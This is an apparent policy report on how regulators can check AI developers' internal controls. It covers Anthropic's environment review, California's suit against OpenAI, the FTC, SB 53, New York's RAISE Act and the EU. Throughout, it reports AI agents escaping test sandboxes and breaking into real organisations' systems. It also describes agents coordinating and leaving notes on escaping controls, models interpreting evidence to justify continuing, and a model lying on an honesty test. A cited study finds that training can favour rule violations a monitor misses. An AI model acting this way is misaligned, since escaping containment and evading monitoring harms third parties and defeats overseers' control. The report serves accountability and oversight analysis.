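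Change control is slower and more expensive. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the software, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as broken tasks and rewards a model could get by cheating. Some flawed environments still stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

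The freeze shows that a leading developer can stop and apply change control when it considers a problem serious. But in the same month, one of its models broke into a real organisation's systems from a test machine. Anthropic acknowledges that its security work that spring did not cover evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. An inspector who had examined only the training controls would have judged the company too favourably.

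### What voluntary disclosure shows

Anthropic's disclosures can be read as evidence that internal review works. The company began its search without a complaint from a victim and published its findings a week later. It then reported the case its first search had missed and corrected its account. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but in September it concluded that its models had also acted recklessly and had interpreted evidence about their surroundings in ways that justified continuing.

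But the speed of the search also counts against Anthropic. If two days were enough to find three intrusions in July, a similar search could have found the January one in February. Anthropic had the records and the tools, but apparently lacked a reason to look until outsiders gave it one. OpenAI's announcement prompted the first search, and Anthropic found the fourth case because it was preparing transcripts for METR. A regulator can therefore learn more from the long delay than from the quick response, because the delay shows how well the controls worked when nobody expected outsiders to examine them.

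Anthropic has given METR an initial eight weeks, transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission for employees to share confidential information. Anthropic chose these terms itself, though they are broader than those OpenAI gave METR. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, welcomed the October disclosures but said they underscored the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

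Voluntary disclosure also lets a company decide what counts as an incident. Irregular says it told the relevant developers about its problems in late July. Google contacted the affected companies, but said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal approached it in September. Its explanation was that the episode was "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026). This is a weak reason for silence, because people outside Google had an interest in knowing that its test machines were online, whether or not the model was misaligned. Anthropic's change of mind in September also shows that a company's first classification can be wrong.

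A legal duty to disclose would remove that choice, and Cross reports that the White House has already told AI companies that immediate disclosure of unauthorised agent behaviour is "not optional". But penalties for the errors that companies disclose could discourage them from looking. Suppose an error has a one in ten chance of coming to light without a search, and the fine is $10 million whether or not the company reports the error itself. A company that has the error and never looks faces an expected fine of $1 million, while one that looks, finds it and reports it pays $10 million. Ignoring the cost of the search and the benefit of fixing the error, looking is cheaper only if the fine for a self-reported error is below $1 million.

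A similar problem arises in training models. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses an agent that earns reward for finishing a task and loses some only when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. If breaking the rule still increases the agent's reward on average, training can favour violations that the monitor misses, and more training can make the agent better at evading the monitor.

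Regulators could reduce the fine for self-reported errors, but in this example the discount would have to exceed 90%. They could also penalise developers for skipping a check instead of for the error it would have revealed. If the law required developers to verify test machines before every run and keep the results, a company could not lower its risk of a fine by not looking for errors, because an inspector could ask for those records whether or not anything had gone wrong.

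## California and the Federal Trade Commission: consumer-protection law applied to developers' controls

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and other escapes by its AI agents. The state relied on two laws that predate the AI industry. Its Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law lets officials stop activities that endanger the community. A case under either law can depend on whether a company's internal controls worked, although neither law requires a company to have them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, and other states' attorneys general have also opened inquiries.

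### What California alleges

The case, *People v. OpenAI*, is in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General pleads the state's facts "based on information and belief", meaning the state believes they are true but has yet to prove them.

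California mainly alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. According to the state, OpenAI assured people that its experiments were under strict control and constant oversight, but in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models, and it blames a culture that put growth and speed ahead of safety.

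OpenAI's technical report supports part of this account by describing the missed signs of May and June. California alleges that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only when Hugging Face informed it, but according to the technical report, the discovery began with an internal alert. Which version is correct determines whether any of OpenAI's detective controls worked.

Some of California's allegations go beyond the Hugging Face attack. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists incidents that the state cites, including those at the software repository RubyGems, the German site DseWiki and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Agents also allegedly took data from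 Australian government websites. OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and the state alleges that in some cases the agents accessed employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without a definition of losing control. It could cover both an agent that opened a forbidden web page and one that broke into a database. It is also unclear how many test runs OpenAI searched, so the figure cannot be used to compare its record with Anthropic's.

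Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September. California alleges that the company replied with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, and refused to give details of every incident it knew about. The state accuses OpenAI of repeated obstruction, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). If the allegation is true, Bonta obtained less by subpoena than METR's invited investigators, who were at least able to read transcripts of the agents' runs.

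### How a safety statement becomes evidence

A deception case starts with a company's public statements about its safeguards. California alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told users and the public that it had appropriate safeguards throughout development, including robust monitoring and secure sandboxes.

An investigator then obtains internal records from the same period, such as monitoring logs, alerts, written policies and staff messages, and compares them with each statement. The investigator checks, for example, whether the monitor ran on these tests and whether the sandbox had a known hole when the company called it secure. Where the records and the statement differ, the state's lawyers allege deception, arguing that the statement was likely to mislead its readers. Under the Unfair Competition Law, California does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to mislead anyone or that a customer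 lost money.

For example, OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitors covered many training runs but not the ExploitGym tests. If a developer in that position had written "we monitor our models throughout development", an investigator could use its own logs to show that the statement was false. The developer could avoid this by writing "we monitor many of our training runs", which would be true and would leave the investigator with no false statement to allege, even though the same tests would have run without the monitor.

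The same limit applies to internal policies, because a company can break its own rule without breaking the law. The breach helps the state's case if the company told outsiders that it followed the rule, or if the breach shows that managers knew of a danger and carried on. To prove either, California would need evidence of what staff did on particular days, the same evidence an auditor would need to judge operating effectiveness.

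OpenAI could argue that "robust" and "appropriate" are statements of opinion, because courts often treat vague praise that way. A statement that test machines are isolated from the internet is easier to prove false. California has also had to allege a gap between OpenAI's statements and its practices before seeing most of the records. It may get those records through the lawsuit, because each side in a civil case can demand documents and question witnesses under oath. The state could ask for the staff messages from the days before OpenAI restarted its tests in July.

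### Public nuisance

The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI has published about safety. A public nuisance is a condition that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or property of a considerable number of people. The traditional example is a factory that pollutes the air of a whole district. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, California Attorney General Bonta's office says the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from OpenAI's experiments.

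In a nuisance claim, the state has to show that the danger is substantial, that OpenAI caused it, and that it is unreasonable given the usefulness of the work. Internal records still matter, but mainly as evidence of what the company knew. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable in nuisance for lead paint in older homes because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was hazardous. California could similarly use the forbidden internet access that an OpenAI team found in May, and the advice on 27 June not to stop the run, to show what OpenAI knew.

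An order to end a nuisance requires a danger that still exists. OpenAI can argue that the attack on Hugging Face ended in July and that it has since rebuilt its controls, but that argument is weakened because another research model escaped on 20 September, after the first repairs.

Courts have also resisted extending nuisance law to modern products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned an opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, holding that nuisance law did not cover the marketing and sale of lawful medicines. California's case against OpenAI seems closer to a traditional nuisance case, because OpenAI did not sell the prototype to anyone. It ran the dangerous activity on its own machines, and the harm spread to its neighbours on the network.

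### Counting the violations

California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant that a court finds responsible, according to Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*. If the court counted 80 losses of control once each, the penalty would be

80 × $2,500 = $200,000

per defendant, or $400,000 for the two together. That is about what METR's free use of OpenAI's models was worth, and it would not change how a large AI developer runs its tests.

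However, incidents may be the wrong unit for counting violations. In a deception claim, the violation is the misleading statement, and the escape is evidence that the statement was false. A court could therefore count the statements or the people who received them, which would give very different totals.

| What the court counts | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of control in testing | 80 | $200,000 |
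| Agents that took part in the Hugging Face attack | about 700 | about $1.75 million |
| Californians who read a misleading statement (invented figure) | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The second row is the least likely, because the law punishes business practices and an agent's part in an attack is not obviously a separate practice. The third has some precedent. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial court had counted each marketing communication as a violation and imposed $1,250 for each.

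Raising the penalty per violation would matter much less than changing what counts as a violation. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation in a separate suit over ChatGPT. At that rate, 80 incidents would bring a penalty of $800,000, four times as much as in California. Counting each of a million readers as a violation, instead of each incident, would multiply the penalty by 12,500.

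A judge would probably impose far less than the maximum in the third row, because the law lets the court consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was and what the defendant can afford. California also left out a claim under the state's false advertising law, which has its own penalties. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief* against Hyundai and Kia also invoked that law, but the title page of the OpenAI complaint cites only unfair competition and nuisance.

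### What an injunction could change

The state also wants OpenAI to restore money that people lost, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and end the danger. For internal controls, the most important request is for an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. OpenAI adopted its rule on severe alerts voluntarily in August and can drop it at any time. If an injunction contained the same rule, OpenAI would need the court's permission to drop it and would face sanctions for ignoring it. An order that delayed a training run until OpenAI had verified its test machines could easily cost the company more than $200,000.

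Such an order is difficult to write. A duty to maintain "adequate safeguards" would leave both sides arguing over its meaning. A duty to pause within 30 minutes of an alert is clear, but could be obsolete in a year if agents act faster or the monitoring changes. Judges are not experts in containing AI agents, so the two sides would probably negotiate the details in a settlement. They could agree on a documented safety process and an outside assessor, as the FTC and Facebook did for privacy.

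California has already tried a negotiated approach with OpenAI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) announced concessions meant to ensure that the company would prioritise safety after its corporate restructuring. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), relaying a Politico report, describes a binding agreement that required, among other things, an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The Hugging Face attack came less than nine months later. The committee may have prevented other failures, but it can review only what reaches it, and OpenAI's leaders did not know about the agents' message board in July. An injunction would do more good if it specified which alerts and test records staff must pass upwards and let someone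 outside the company check that they did.

Bonta was still presenting the lawsuit to the public in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after they receive a complaint, so in early December the case is at an early stage and the allegations remain untested.

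### The federal investigation

The FTC opened its investigation in the summer and confirmed it on 30 September. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that it concerns the risks the companies' technology poses to consumers. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) reports that technology leaders had signed a self-regulation accord at the White House the day before the FTC's confirmation.

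On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a kind of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI, Anthropic over consumer harms* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the investigation as saying that each demand was more than 50 pages long. The agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Its lawyers could use these to compare what the companies told customers with what their staff did, as a deception case requires.

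Curi's source also said that the FTC planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to other AI organisations later. Those demands could be valuable if they cover testing contractors such as Irregular, whose test machines were mistakenly online. An investigator with records from both the developer and the contractor can check who was supposed to verify the connection.

The FTC can act against unfair practices as well as deceptive ones. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and its benefits do not outweigh that injury. The agency can therefore challenge weak controls without finding a false statement, much as California can under nuisance law. But it may have trouble showing injury to consumers, because the main victims of the July attack were Hugging Face and other organisations with accounts online,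 and OpenAI was not selling them the prototype. The FTC would have an easier case if it could show that the agents reached consumers' personal data, or that paying customers relied on misleading claims about safety.

The FTC generally seeks an order rather than a fine for a first offence, and can seek penalties if the company breaches the order. Its investigation is therefore more likely to end in binding requirements for controls than in a large initial penalty. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas and declined further comment. The agency does not appear to have brought a case by early December.

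### Inquiries by other states

State attorneys general were examining OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. On 12 June a coalition subpoenaed the company about matters including advertising, health data, children and "company policies", according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026). *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) puts the coalition at 42 members. The inquiry could produce evidence about internal controls, but it began with ChatGPT's effects on users.

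Fifteen attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, they told the company to preserve all relevant records, protect employees who report unlawful or harmful conduct, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it could show that the testing was safe. The records they wanted included any notes an agent had left "for future versions of itself" on escaping OpenAI's controls, according to Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*.

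Only a court order, not the letter, could compel OpenAI to stop testing. The demand to preserve records has more force, because a court may punish a company that destroys evidence after such a notice. Protecting employees could matter just as much, because the staff who saw the forbidden internet access in May may be the best witnesses to what the company did about it.

Pennsylvania's announcement wrongly states that OpenAI "released" the experimental model in July. OpenAI never released it, so the incident is an awkward fit for consumer law, which mostly deals with products that reach customers. Florida's suit of 1 June fits that law better. It also combines claims of deception and public nuisance, but the alleged danger is ChatGPT itself, which millions of people use.

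### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI says the California suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. In a statement quoted by Smalley, the company cites its technical report, an independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations, stronger safeguards, and a new framework for finding and disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also says it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, a claim that contradicts the state's account of the subpoenas.

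The first complaint has some merit. Anthropic's and Google's models also broke into real systems from test machines, and Johnson notes that, according to METR's statement to Congress, many developers rely mainly on other AI systems or on written instructions to restrain the models they test. Common practice could help OpenAI on the nuisance claim, where the court must decide what was reasonable. It is a weak defence to the deception claim, because each company is responsible for its own statements. OpenAI's staff also had warnings, which Anthropic's apparently did not.

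The published reports cannot replace the records California wants, because METR's terms were too narrow to establish who at OpenAI knew what. But much of what the public knows about the May and June warnings comes from OpenAI, and a court could reduce any penalty for that disclosure to encourage other developers to be as candid.

### Would companies promise less?

A company can make its claims match its practice by improving the practice or by weakening the claims, and weakening the claims is usually cheaper. Suppose that a monitoring system costs $30 million and that promising customers such monitoring brings in $20 million of business. If the expected cost of a deception suit is $2 million, a company that cares only about money makes the promise without building the system and gains $18 million. If the expected cost of the suit rises to $35 million, the false promise loses $15 million,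 while building the system and keeping the promise loses $10 million. The company then does best by making no promise and leaving its tests unmonitored.

If the promise brings in $40 million instead, the company gains $10 million by building the system and only $5 million by bluffing, so the threat of a suit improves safety. The result depends on whether customers, investors or business partners will pay for a believable promise, and they may pay little for controls on prototypes they will never use.

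Unclear wording can also help a developer avoid enforcement. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a claim by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released a model without safeguards required by its own safety framework. OpenAI said the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". Lawyers may well respond to that exchange by advising developers to keep their commitments vague.

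OpenAI has so far done the opposite. On 18 November, two days after California sued, it published the description of its controls that includes the 35-second shutdown, a specific claim that an investigator could test against the logs. OpenAI had probably drafted the description before the suit, so its publication is weak evidence about the suit's effect, but the company evidently saw some value in making detailed promises while under investigation.

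The objection is strongest against a regulator that can punish only false statements. A company can be liable for nuisance even if it said nothing about its controls, and an injunction can require a control that the company never advertised. A legislature can also require developers to publish their safety rules, as California did in SB 53.

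## California's SB 53 and its successors: a company's own safety framework made binding

SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they assess and limit severe risks from their models. A developer that departs from its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. California only has to show that the developer broke a rule in the framework, whereas in its consumer-protection suit against OpenAI it must also connect each broken internal rule to a deception or a danger to the public.

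Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, reproduces the text in *California SB 53 September 2025*. Most of the law's duties apply to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained or started training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

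Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have required outside audits and shutdown mechanisms and imposed liability for catastrophic harm, according to Lawfare. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, accepted several cuts to SB 53. The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, and some kinds of incident became reportable only if they caused actual harm, according to an analysis for the California Assembly.

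### What a developer has to write and report

The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten topics, including how it decides that a model's abilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. Two of the topics directly concern internal controls. The developer must describe the "internal governance practices" that make sure staff carry out the rest of the framework. It must also describe how it manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight.

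SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

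The law sets no minimum standard for any of the ten topics. On internal governance, OpenAI uses its framework to name the two companies in its group responsible for compliance, promise "ongoing legal and compliance reviews", and refer readers to an older policy for details. An auditor could check that the reviews took place, but could not tell from the framework what they should have covered.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The public cannot obtain these summaries.

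Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

The law also protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of such incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a breach of the law, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must provide an anonymous reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Directors could then learn of a warning even if a manager wanted to ignore it, but quarterly sharing may be too slow. A warning raised in late May might not have reached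 OpenAI's directors before the July attack.

The San Francisco Public Press article *California's new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* objects that SB 53's protections leave out thousands of employees, as well as freelancers and board members. The criticism is fair for freelancers but overstates the gap for employees. METR's guide for laboratory staff, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), notes that an older law protects every employee in California who reports a breach of any statute, including SB 53. An engineer outside the safety team is therefore protected when reporting that the company broke its framework, but less so when reporting a danger that the framework does not address. A vague framework thus weakens this safeguard too.

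### Why the law missed the Hugging Face attack

Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California said OpenAI's July attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law defines four categories of critical safety incident, and three clearly do not fit the attack.

Loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) counts only if it causes death or injury, and OpenAI's agents injured nobody. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the known damage at Hugging Face was far below $1 billion.

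The fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It excludes evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". This exception applies only to the fourth category, and only to tests meant to make a model deceive its developer. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that evaluation, ExploitGym, was meant to make models hack. The state's lawyers could therefore argue that the attack qualified. They would have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, rather than merely slipping through a software flaw, and that the deception made a catastrophe materially more likely.

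By the time SB 53 passed, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* had pointed out that developers need not report hacking that does no harm. Mission Local notes that the law also did not cover later incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

A duty to report the July attack would have added little, because OpenAI announced it the day after evidence emerged linking it to Hugging Face's intruder. A duty to report the earlier escapes could have been more useful. OpenAI's on-call staff discovered on 27 June that a model had broken through its network limits. If the law had covered such escapes, a 15-day deadline would have fallen on 12 July, the second day of the main intrusion. With a 72-hour deadline, the state would have known by 30 June, eleven days before the intrusion began. An official would still have had to read the report, understand it and press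 OpenAI to stop the test.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents. Kodama and Chen report that it requires more detailed frameworks than SB 53 but is otherwise quite similar. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, her office announced larger penalties for repeat violations and a new oversight office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

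| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who oversees developers | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | Office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General sues |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
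| Compulsory outside audit | No | No |

New York's choice of agency may matter more than its penalties. The Department of Financial Services already employs people who examine companies' controls, while California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. The department's experience will help only if its new office can demand developers' records.

Without a compulsory audit, the developer decides how much outsiders see. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards. OpenAI's framework states only that the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts", which is so permissive that it would be hard to violate.

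Illinois has also enacted a law based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

### The allegation about OpenAI's Astra release

In September 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had accused OpenAI in February, alleged that the company had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. The new complaint concerns the framework OpenAI published in May, which sorts severe risks into four categories: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. For most of these categories, the framework describes three tiers of increasingly dangerous abilities.

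Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them in any category. The missing tier for loss of control is the most striking, because OpenAI released Astra less than two months after disclosing the Hugging Face attack.

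OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It had published evaluations of these models under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra's cyber risk "critical", the highest level. OpenAI calls that framework the foundation of its approach and says the newer document explains how its practices fit the law. The Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control. If so, those evaluations cannot fill that gap.

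To win a case, the Attorney General would first have to show that the law covers OpenAI and that the May document is binding. This should be easy, since OpenAI identifies the document as its framework under SB 53.

Proving that OpenAI broke a commitment would be harder. According to the framework, the company estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and most of its loss-of-control tiers "remain exploratory", so OpenAI could argue that assigning Astra a tier was not yet practicable. In firmer passages, the company says it reviews the tiers in each category when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk, records why that risk is acceptable, and publishes "details of these assessments" when a model launches. None of these passages commits it to publishing the tier itself.

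The Attorney General would then need OpenAI's internal records, because the tiers could be missing for two reasons. If OpenAI assessed the risk of losing control of Astra and left out the result, it probably broke both its own promise to publish and the legal requirement to summarise assessments in the transparency report. If it made no assessment, the state would have to prove that the framework required one. The most useful document to request is the written justification for accepting each model's risks. If OpenAI never wrote one for Astra, it would struggle to defend itself with the words "where appropriate and practicable", because they do not qualify its promise to write one.

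OpenAI could also argue that it published the substance under another name. Its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports tests in which Astra was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take misaligned and potentially destructive actions, such as making unauthorised transactions. A court might accept these results as details of a loss-of-control assessment. On the public evidence, OpenAI left out something that a reader of its framework would expect, but it is uncertain whether OpenAI broke the law. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

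The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, had also depended on wording. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI had rated the model a high cyber risk. The company said the extra safeguards were necessary only if such a model could also work independently for long periods, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. A developer can thus make a promise depend on a condition that nobody can reliably test. The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and when it sued OpenAI in November, it relied on older laws.

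The state may have a better case over the events of early July than over the missing tiers. OpenAI's framework describes incident investigations as determining the root cause, but OpenAI restarted its tests before finding out why its agents had been working together. The company could answer that its staff were handling a security problem under a separate plan, or that the framework did not apply to an unreleased prototype. The second answer would be risky, because SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, including from models that get around oversight. If OpenAI's framework left out such a model, the state could ask whether the framework itself complied with the law.

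### Who should write the standard

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to suggest a different approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended one based on "trust but verify". Ziosi and colleagues (2026) make the fullest case for this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. They argue that early rules may lock in methods that do not work, while delay leaves the public exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards, since they have most of the expertise, and makes them disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules later. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) had made a similar point about the value of evidence soon after Newsom signed SB 53.

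The Midas complaint gives this view some support. Within four months of OpenAI publishing its framework, a small nonprofit had compared it with three model releases and found a discrepancy that OpenAI had to answer for. The Carnegie report also accepts that SB 53 is only a first step, and that California needs better ways to evaluate models and fuller information about serious incidents. (Contributors to the report have since taken jobs at Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.)

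So far, though, the law relies much more on trust than on verification. It gives nobody a routine right to visit a developer and read its logs. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that officials have no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher raises the problem, on behalf of the Midas Project, that companies write the standard by which the state judges them. Better inspections would not solve this. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new compliance framework, separate from its more detailed voluntary policy. According to Gallagher, the new document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic complied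 with it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the voluntary policy's central commitment, which was to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Dropping it did not violate SB 53 because the commitment was outside the legal framework.

The incentive to be vague is easy to see in the earlier example of a developer whose engineers had to stop a run within ten minutes of an alert, and who failed to do so in eleven of thirty cases. If that rule were in the developer's framework, the state could seek up to

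11 × $1 million = $11 million.

If the framework promised only to "respond to alerts as appropriate", the state would have to prove that each of the eleven decisions was inappropriate, and it might fail to prove any of them was. The company with the better rule would therefore pay more for the same mistakes.

xAI made a checkable promise in its August 2025 framework, which barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. Gallagher reports that a week later, before SB 53 was in force, the company released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on that test, arguing that the limit did not apply to a model built for coding.

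SB 53 has some defences against weakened or broken promises, which make companies more honest about their safety standards but do not raise those standards. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public can at least see when a promise has been weakened. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear. Anthropic can therefore drop a commitment from its voluntary policy but cannot falsely claim to still follow it.

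Gallagher's objection therefore seems right about controls where good practice is already clear. A state doesn't need years of evidence to require developers to check that a test machine is offline before running a hacking test on it. It could make a few such controls compulsory and leave developers to design the rest. The Carnegie argument is more persuasive for open questions, such as how to measure whether a model could escape human control. For these, Gallagher suggests following the model used in accounting, where a private board of experts writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. Such a board could probably update its rules faster than a legislature, and the companies it covered would not be writing their own rules.

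### California's plans for compulsory standards

Newsom has moved partly towards this view. In September 2026 he ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November.

The main proposal is for the state to set baseline standards and for independent testers to check developers during training and development as well as at release. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also announces plans to expand incident reporting and require verified shutdown procedures. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

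Verified shutdown procedures would address the trouble OpenAI had turning off its prototype in July. Wider reporting would help if it covered escapes that injure nobody. California has also begun preparing for outside checks. Newsom recently signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors.

OpenAI supports part of this programme. In August it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, and stronger cybersecurity, although it had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. In Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, warns that the cost of complying with such requirements could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors. SB 53's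 revenue threshold of $500 million spares start-ups most of the burden for now. But the governor's announcement refers to standards that "all AI companies must follow", and Kimura's warning would deserve attention if California lowered the threshold.

The announcement did not change the law, and most of its proposals would need new legislation. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so the legislature and the next governor will decide whether to enact them.

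## The European Union: a code of practice and requests for information

California's SB 53 lets each developer decide how strict its own safety framework is, while the European Union sets more of the standard itself. The EU's AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, and a code of practice describes how a company can organise its managers, staff and auditors to do so. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to demand documents, test models and impose fines. But it is disputed whether these powers cover a prototype that a company uses only for its own tests, like the one behind most of OpenAI's July attack.

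### What signing the code does

The Act's strictest duties fall on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks.

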